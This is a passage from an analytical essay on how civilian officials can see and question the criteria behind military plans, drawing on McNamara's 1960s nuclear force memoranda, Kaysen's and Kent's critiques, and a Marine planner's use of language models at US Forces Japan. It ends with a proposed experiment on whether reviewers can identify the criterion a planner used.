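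However, a critic that uses the same target list will count the same inflatable decoys as targets. It may also make the same mistakes as the planner. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it didn't recognize correct answers to questions it had gotten wrong. An officer may waste time on bad objections from a weaker model, and learns little when a similar model finds no problems.

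The services may supply some of the missing rivalry. Echevarria expects their divisions to persist, and perhaps worsen, as they argue about which analytical findings to adopt. Civilians may also buy their own analytics, as he predicts. But if the Army, the Navy and the minister all hire the company with the best record, they will get one company's opinion rather than competing analyses.

Suppliers have their own reasons to object. A company that lost a contract would gladly show that the winner's planner counts decoys, much as Boeing's senator gladly asked about the TFX. But it would need access to the winner's planner and data, which both the winner and the ministry have reasons to refuse. Suppliers can also object to how their customers use a model, as Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon shows, but an argument over permitted uses may not address the criterion. If a contract allows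 airstrikes, plans A and B are both permitted, and the supplier has no particular reason to care which one the minister chooses.

### What would count as a rival

A useful rival needs separate data, a different criterion, access to the person who decides, and a reason to object. Without separate data, it repeats the planner's factual mistakes. With the same criterion, it can correct the estimates for plans A and B but not the value of w. A rival without access may be right too late, as the Center for Naval Analyses was. A rival without a reason to object may not look for problems, or may give up after the first refusal.

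| Possible rival | Separate data | Different criterion | Access | Reason to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Navy in the carrier dispute | Yes, from its own ships | Yes | Yes, through Korth | Yes, it wanted a nuclear fleet |
| Jackson's subcommittee | Some, from earlier hearings | Yes | Yes, but years after the decision | Yes |
| The same model, told to criticize | No | Only if staff supply one | Only through staff | No |
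| Another company's planner, run by the same staff | Usually no | Perhaps | Only through staff | No |
| Another commander who needs the same aircraft | Some | Yes | If the minister allows it | Yes |

The last row suggests an easy way to preserve rivalry. Plan A loses 40 aircraft, and another commander may be counting on some of them next month. If the ministry lets that commander's staff run the planner with their own intelligence and their own w before the minister decides, he has good reason to look for decoys in the target list. He will probably exaggerate the value of an aircraft, just as the first commander may understate it. The minister would then have two values for w and know which commander proposed each.

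The two commanders could still make a private deal, with one accepting plan A in return for first claim on next month's replacements. The minister could make this harder by requiring the second commander to write down his w before he sees the first commander's recommendation. The second commander might also have little reason to object to a plan that gives civilian deaths no weight, since he loses no aircraft when civilians die. Someone else, perhaps from the foreign ministry, would need the same access to the planner and the job of arguing for a higher weight.

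## What civilian leaders have been shown in practice

An official who wants a planner to give civilian deaths more weight must first find out how much weight they have now. In the 1960s, McNamara publicly announced the main criterion for American nuclear forces. He called it assured destruction, meaning that the United States should be able to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a surprise attack. This is the best Cold War example of a visible criterion, but it left a good deal unexplained.

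### The threshold

McNamara quantified the idea in a December 1964 memorandum to President Johnson, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter Moscow. But he thought it reasonable to assume that the Soviet Union would cease to exist as a national society if it lost about a quarter of its people, or 55 million, and more than two-thirds of its industry. Enthoven and Smith later gave the threshold as 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book.

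The memorandum estimated the damage from different numbers of one-megaton warheads, assuming that Soviet cities had little protection from fallout. The third column of this table gives the additional deaths per warhead added.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Extra deaths per 100 added warheads | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 25 million | 50 percent |
| 200 | 46 million | 21 million | 65 percent |
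| 400 | 68 million | 11 million | 74 percent |
| 800 | 94 million | 6.5 million | 77 percent |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 3.8 million | 79 percent |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 2.3 million | 80 percent |

Returns diminish because each additional warhead hits a smaller city. Beyond about 850 warheads, the targets have fewer than 20,000 inhabitants. Enthoven and Smith's table shows the same pattern with higher figures. In it, 100 warheads kill 37 million people and destroy 59 percent of industry, and 200 kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry. The book's estimate for 100 warheads is 12 million deaths higher than the memorandum's, so the estimates must have depended heavily on their assumptions.

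The flattening curve supports only part of McNamara's threshold. The case is strong for industry, since going from 400 warheads to 800 destroys just 3 percent more of it. But those 400 extra warheads kill another 26 million people, slightly more than the first 100 do. Whether that adds to deterrence depends on what Soviet leaders feared, which the table doesn't measure. Someone who thought 25 million deaths would deter them could have stopped at 100 warheads. Diminishing returns were a good reason not to go far beyond the threshold, but they did not determine where to set it. James Schlesinger, then a RAND analyst, wrote in 1967 that "political or psychological assessments unavoidably play a role" in measures for such large problems (quoted in Watts). Enthoven and Smith called the threshold a "judgment" that the president and Congress had accepted.

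Once McNamara had a threshold, he could compare the costs of different ways to meet it. His memorandum priced four forces that could each put about 150 Soviet cities under attack, which was enough. Against existing Soviet defenses, B-52 bombers with a new missile were cheapest, at $1.8 billion over five years. Minuteman missiles cost $2.6 billion, Polaris submarines $4 billion and the Air Force's proposed new bomber at least $6 billion. If the Soviets improved their defenses, Minuteman would be cheapest at $4.5 billion, and the B-52s would cost $5.4 billion. The threshold alone therefore did not determine which weapon was cheapest.

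### What the threshold did not explain

The State Department notes that people knew and debated these figures at the time, and that McNamara used them in his annual statements to Congress. A senator who thought killing 15 percent of the population was enough could work out that the country needed to deliver only 100 warheads. He could also dispute how pessimistic the planning should be, because McNamara said in a public speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, that security depended on assuming a "worst plausible case."

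However, the threshold did not explain why the United States wanted so many missiles. By the memorandum's own estimate, even after a Soviet first strike, the missiles already authorized could kill 105 million people without any bombers, nearly twice the threshold.

Carl Kaysen of President Kennedy's national security staff had noticed a similar problem a year earlier. His *Comment on DOD Memorandum* (1963) compared three years of McNamara's proposals. In 1961, McNamara had justified his missiles by their ability to strike Soviet forces in a controlled way. In 1962 he emphasized limiting damage to the United States, and in 1963 he emphasized assured destruction. Over the same three years, the proposed total went from 1,987 missiles to 2,163 and back down to 1,972. If the criterion had determined the size of the force, changing the criterion should have changed the force noticeably. Kaysen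 suggested that McNamara might have chosen the smallest numbers he thought the services would accept. He predicted that Enthoven would answer him by changing the rationale and keeping the figures.

Kaysen also examined the choice between 950 and 1,200 Minuteman missiles. Under expected conditions, the larger force raised Soviet deaths from 68 to 71 percent, an increase he thought clearly didn't justify the extra missiles. Under pessimistic conditions, it raised them from 25 to 30 percent, but that case required six separate things to go wrong at once. Even if each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all six happening would be less than 2 percent. The extra 250 missiles would cost about a billion dollars over five years. Kaysen thought that the same argument, with small changes of emphasis, could justify 950.

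His explanation of McNamara's motives was, as he acknowledged, a guess. The comparison of the three budgets is better evidence that the stated criterion did not fully determine them. Kennedy's staff could make such comparisons because they saw the drafts. In an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen recalled analyzing McNamara's budget recommendations with the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. But the State Department's *October 1963*, a list of documents from that month, records Kaysen's comments as Top Secret, so the president could use them to question the numbers but the public could not.

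Congress did better when it asked for the assumptions behind a specific figure. In the 1970s, Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, told senators that a limited nuclear war might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties. Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* describes how Senator Clifford Case asked him to explain the calculation. Schlesinger returned with computer results showing about 800,000 deaths from a Soviet attack on all 1,054 American missile silos. The calculation assumed that extensive civil defense was available and used, so the senators could then debate shelters as well as the death toll. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later warned in *The Effects of Nuclear War* that readers of any detailed forecast would learn more about its assumptions than about a real war.

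### Kent's study of the rival aim

Limiting damage, a rival criterion to assured destruction, was measured in American survivors rather than Soviet losses. Glenn Kent's RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), describes the study he led in 1964 as an Air Force brigadier general in the Pentagon's research and engineering office. His team asked how to divide spending among fallout shelters, missile defense, attacks on Soviet missiles and bases, antisubmarine warfare and bomber defense to save the most people from a Soviet attack. They moved money between these programs until an extra dollar saved the same share of the population in each.

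Saving 70 percent of Americans would cost $28 billion, including $5.2 billion for civil defense and $12.8 billion for missile defense, but the Soviets could undo the gain by buying more missiles. According to the published study, the United States would have to spend only 80 cents for every dollar the Soviets spent to keep survival at 70 percent, which suggested it could afford to keep up. But the team had converted Soviet costs at the official exchange rate. When they assumed that Soviet missiles cost about as much as American ones, the figure rose to roughly two dollars, and probably to six at 90 percent survival. Kent says McNamara saw the corrected charts, but someone who relied on the published version could have drawn the opposite conclusion about the same policy.

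As Kent remembers it, McNamara replied that the United States would probably lose this race and should negotiate limits on defenses instead. He also expected critics to say that a plan to save 70 percent would leave some 60 million dead.

The study measured how much industry would survive as well as how many people, and this second measure decided whether to include blast shelters. At high levels of spending, shelters in the largest cities saved at least as many people per dollar as missile defense did, but Kent's team left them out because they protected no factories. Contractors for the civil defense agency objected, without success. A president who saw only the recommended budget would not have known that the team had dropped an option at least as good at saving lives because it did not protect industry.

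Kent wrote more than forty years later and misremembers one important point. The 1964 memorandum names limiting damage as the second objective, after deterrence, but Kent says it disappeared as a stated objective. A Pentagon summary of McNamara's views, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, also says he applied the label "damage limiting" to his strategy that year. The memorandum does support Kent's account of the reasoning, since it says the Soviets could offset American defenses for substantially less than the defenses cost.

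It also gave Johnson cost estimates for the rival aim of limiting American deaths. With no new spending, 163 million Americans would die in a large attack. Spending about $5 billion on fallout shelters would reduce the toll to 120 million. A balanced $30 billion program would reduce it to 78 million if the Soviets struck cities immediately, or 41 million if they waited. Johnson could therefore compare what money would buy under each aim, which gave him much more information than a ranked list of weapons would have given him.

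### Planning at US Forces Japan

Military staffs now use language models in live planning. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) describes what his commander was offered, drawing on his work as a Marine Corps planner at the US Forces Japan headquarters. His team worked mostly on classified networks, using Maven with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. They also experimented with Ask Sage, which gave them access to several models, including OpenAI's.

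The headquarters handles military readiness, relations with an ally, policy and diplomacy, often at the same time. These jobs come from different authorities and have different measures of success. The models produced several competing frames, or definitions of what the command was for. Each arranged the tasks neatly and had a plausible rationale, but each failed in a different place, usually by putting one role above another. Denzel doesn't describe the frames individually, but one built around readiness might have treated diplomacy as a support task, and one built around the alliance might have treated exercises mainly as reassurance.

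The planners recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and functions, and set priorities within each one, rather than pick the frame that fitted best. Denzel believes AI helped them reach this answer because they could easily generate a frame, find where it failed and try another.

Denzel worries that a language model can quickly produce a balanced plan that looks complete although nobody has decided what matters most. He has seen staffs accept such recommendations in place of a decision. If a plan gives equal prominence to "destroying enemy targets" and "preserving the air fleet," people at the briefing who would choose plan A and people who would choose plan B can all approve it. Denzel wants staffs to present AI-generated frames with an analysis of where each one fails, so that the commander can see the choice.

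He also says that no "weighting schemes" can replace a commander's decision about priorities. Ranking the plans at every value of w still leaves a person to choose w. He argues that campaigns succeed by putting some objectives above others, yet in his own case his team recommended leaving the three roles unranked. That may suit a headquarters that answers to several superiors. But if two roles need the same aircraft on the same day, someone still has to rank them, and that person may be a junior officer.

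This is one planner's account, with no comparison team working without AI. Experienced officers might have arrived at the same three roles on their own. The choice also went to a military commander, although civilian officials have an obvious interest in two of the command's jobs, diplomacy and policy. The case is good evidence that language models can help a staff find a hidden choice, but civilians would benefit only if somebody passed that choice on to them.

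### Who sets the criterion first

Several people can change a criterion before it reaches a minister, including the developers who choose what a system optimizes. Simpson points out in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would therefore choose a 90 percent chance of a narrow win over an 89 percent chance of a crushing one. The margin matters little in Go, but a country may care a great deal about how it wins a war.

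Integrators connect the developers' software to the organization that will use it. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that people overlook integrators and blame failures on bad design or user error. At the start of a project, developers, integrators and users agree on what the system should do. But leaders who want advice on whether to go to war may not be able to say more than "give the right advice," so other people have to fill in the details.

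A hypothetical example shows how much those details can affect a recommendation. Suppose a minister would give up one target to save one aircraft, so her w is 1 and she prefers plan B. The integrator connects the planner to a database that counts only aircraft with crews. If 15 of plan A's 40 losses are drones and none of plan B's are, plan A's score becomes 90 − 25w. The software now switches from plan A to plan B at w = 4/3 instead of 2/3, so it ranks plan A first at the minister's w of 1.

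The person who writes the standing prompt then adds that every plan must destroy at least 75 targets, which removes plan B. A staff officer chooses three of the remaining plans for the briefing, and the commander recommends plan A. Each of them could defend their choice. Drones are cheaper than crewed aircraft, for example, and a minimum number of targets may reflect the commander's orders. But the minister might disagree with all of these choices, and if she asks about w, an officer can truthfully tell her that the software used her figure.

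Simpson expects responsibility to move along this chain too. If the military has approved a decision-support system and the commander uses it as instructed, he thinks most of the responsibility for a bad recommendation rests with those who authorized it. His view is persuasive for errors of prediction, because a testing office can check estimates of losses before a war, but the office can't know what an aircraft will be worth in a war that hasn't started. If the commander defers to the testers and they have checked only the predictions, neither the commander nor the testers have chosen w.

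### Rules and records

Some existing rules cover parts of this process. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as quoted by Simpson, defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, "once activated," can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A program that recommends plan A to a commander doesn't meet that definition. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Müller and colleagues think Article 36 arguably applies to AI systems that advise on going to war. But a legal review could approve a planner with any value of w, as long as its plans were lawful.

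NATO's six principles come closer. Müller and colleagues list them as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. A defense ministry could interpret traceability as a duty to record the objective and assumptions behind every recommendation, or more narrowly as a duty to log only the data and software versions. The narrower log would help an engineer find a fault, but a minister couldn't learn from it who had decided to leave out the drones.

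A useful record could fit on one page. For plan A, it would show that the ranking counted targets and crewed aircraft, that the integrator excluded drones, and that the prompt required at least 75 targets. It would also include the value of w, the name of the person who made each choice, and any plan that a rule had removed. McNamara did some of this for nuclear forces in his 1964 memorandum, where he stated the threshold and admitted that it was a judgment. A similar record of where the number of missiles came from would have answered Kaysen's question.

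### A test for civilian reviewers

Researchers could test whether civilian officials can identify the criterion used to plan a military campaign. They would invent several campaigns and assign each a criterion, such as the most targets destroyed, the fewest aircraft lost, the fewest civilian deaths, the lowest cost or the quickest finish. One team of officers would plan each campaign without AI, and another would use an AI planner. Both teams would follow the assigned criterion and write briefings of the same length. Each official would then read one briefing, without knowing which team produced it, and try to name the criterion.

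The researchers would need to check that both teams had followed their instructions, since either the language model or the officers might not apply the criterion they were given. Each reviewer could earn one point for naming what counted most in the ranking and another for naming something important that was left out. To test whether reviewers understood the criterion well enough to use it, a third point would go to those who correctly predicted which of two new plans the team would rank higher. A reviewer guessing at random would earn the first point 20 percent of the time if there were five possible criteria, and the third point half the time.

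With 100 reviewers in each group, a difference between 30 and 50 percent correct would be unlikely to arise by chance, but a difference of five points easily could. The researchers should also give some reviewers a fuller briefing that includes the rejected plans and the weight at which the recommendation changes. If these reviewers did much better with both kinds of plan, a ministry could improve civilian oversight by changing its briefings, whether or not it used AI. Denzel's concern about tidy structure would look justified if reviewers did worse with AI plans even with the fuller briefing. If they did better with AI plans, that would support Coyle's hope that software can make goals explicit.

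In a few of the briefings, the stated criterion should differ from the one used to rank the plans. For instance, the stated criterion might be limiting losses, while the plans are ranked by targets alone. In 1963, any official who read McNamara's draft could have named assured destruction as the reason for 1,200 Minuteman missiles. Kaysen checked that criterion against the numbers from earlier years, and reviewers should get credit on these briefings only if they make a similar check.
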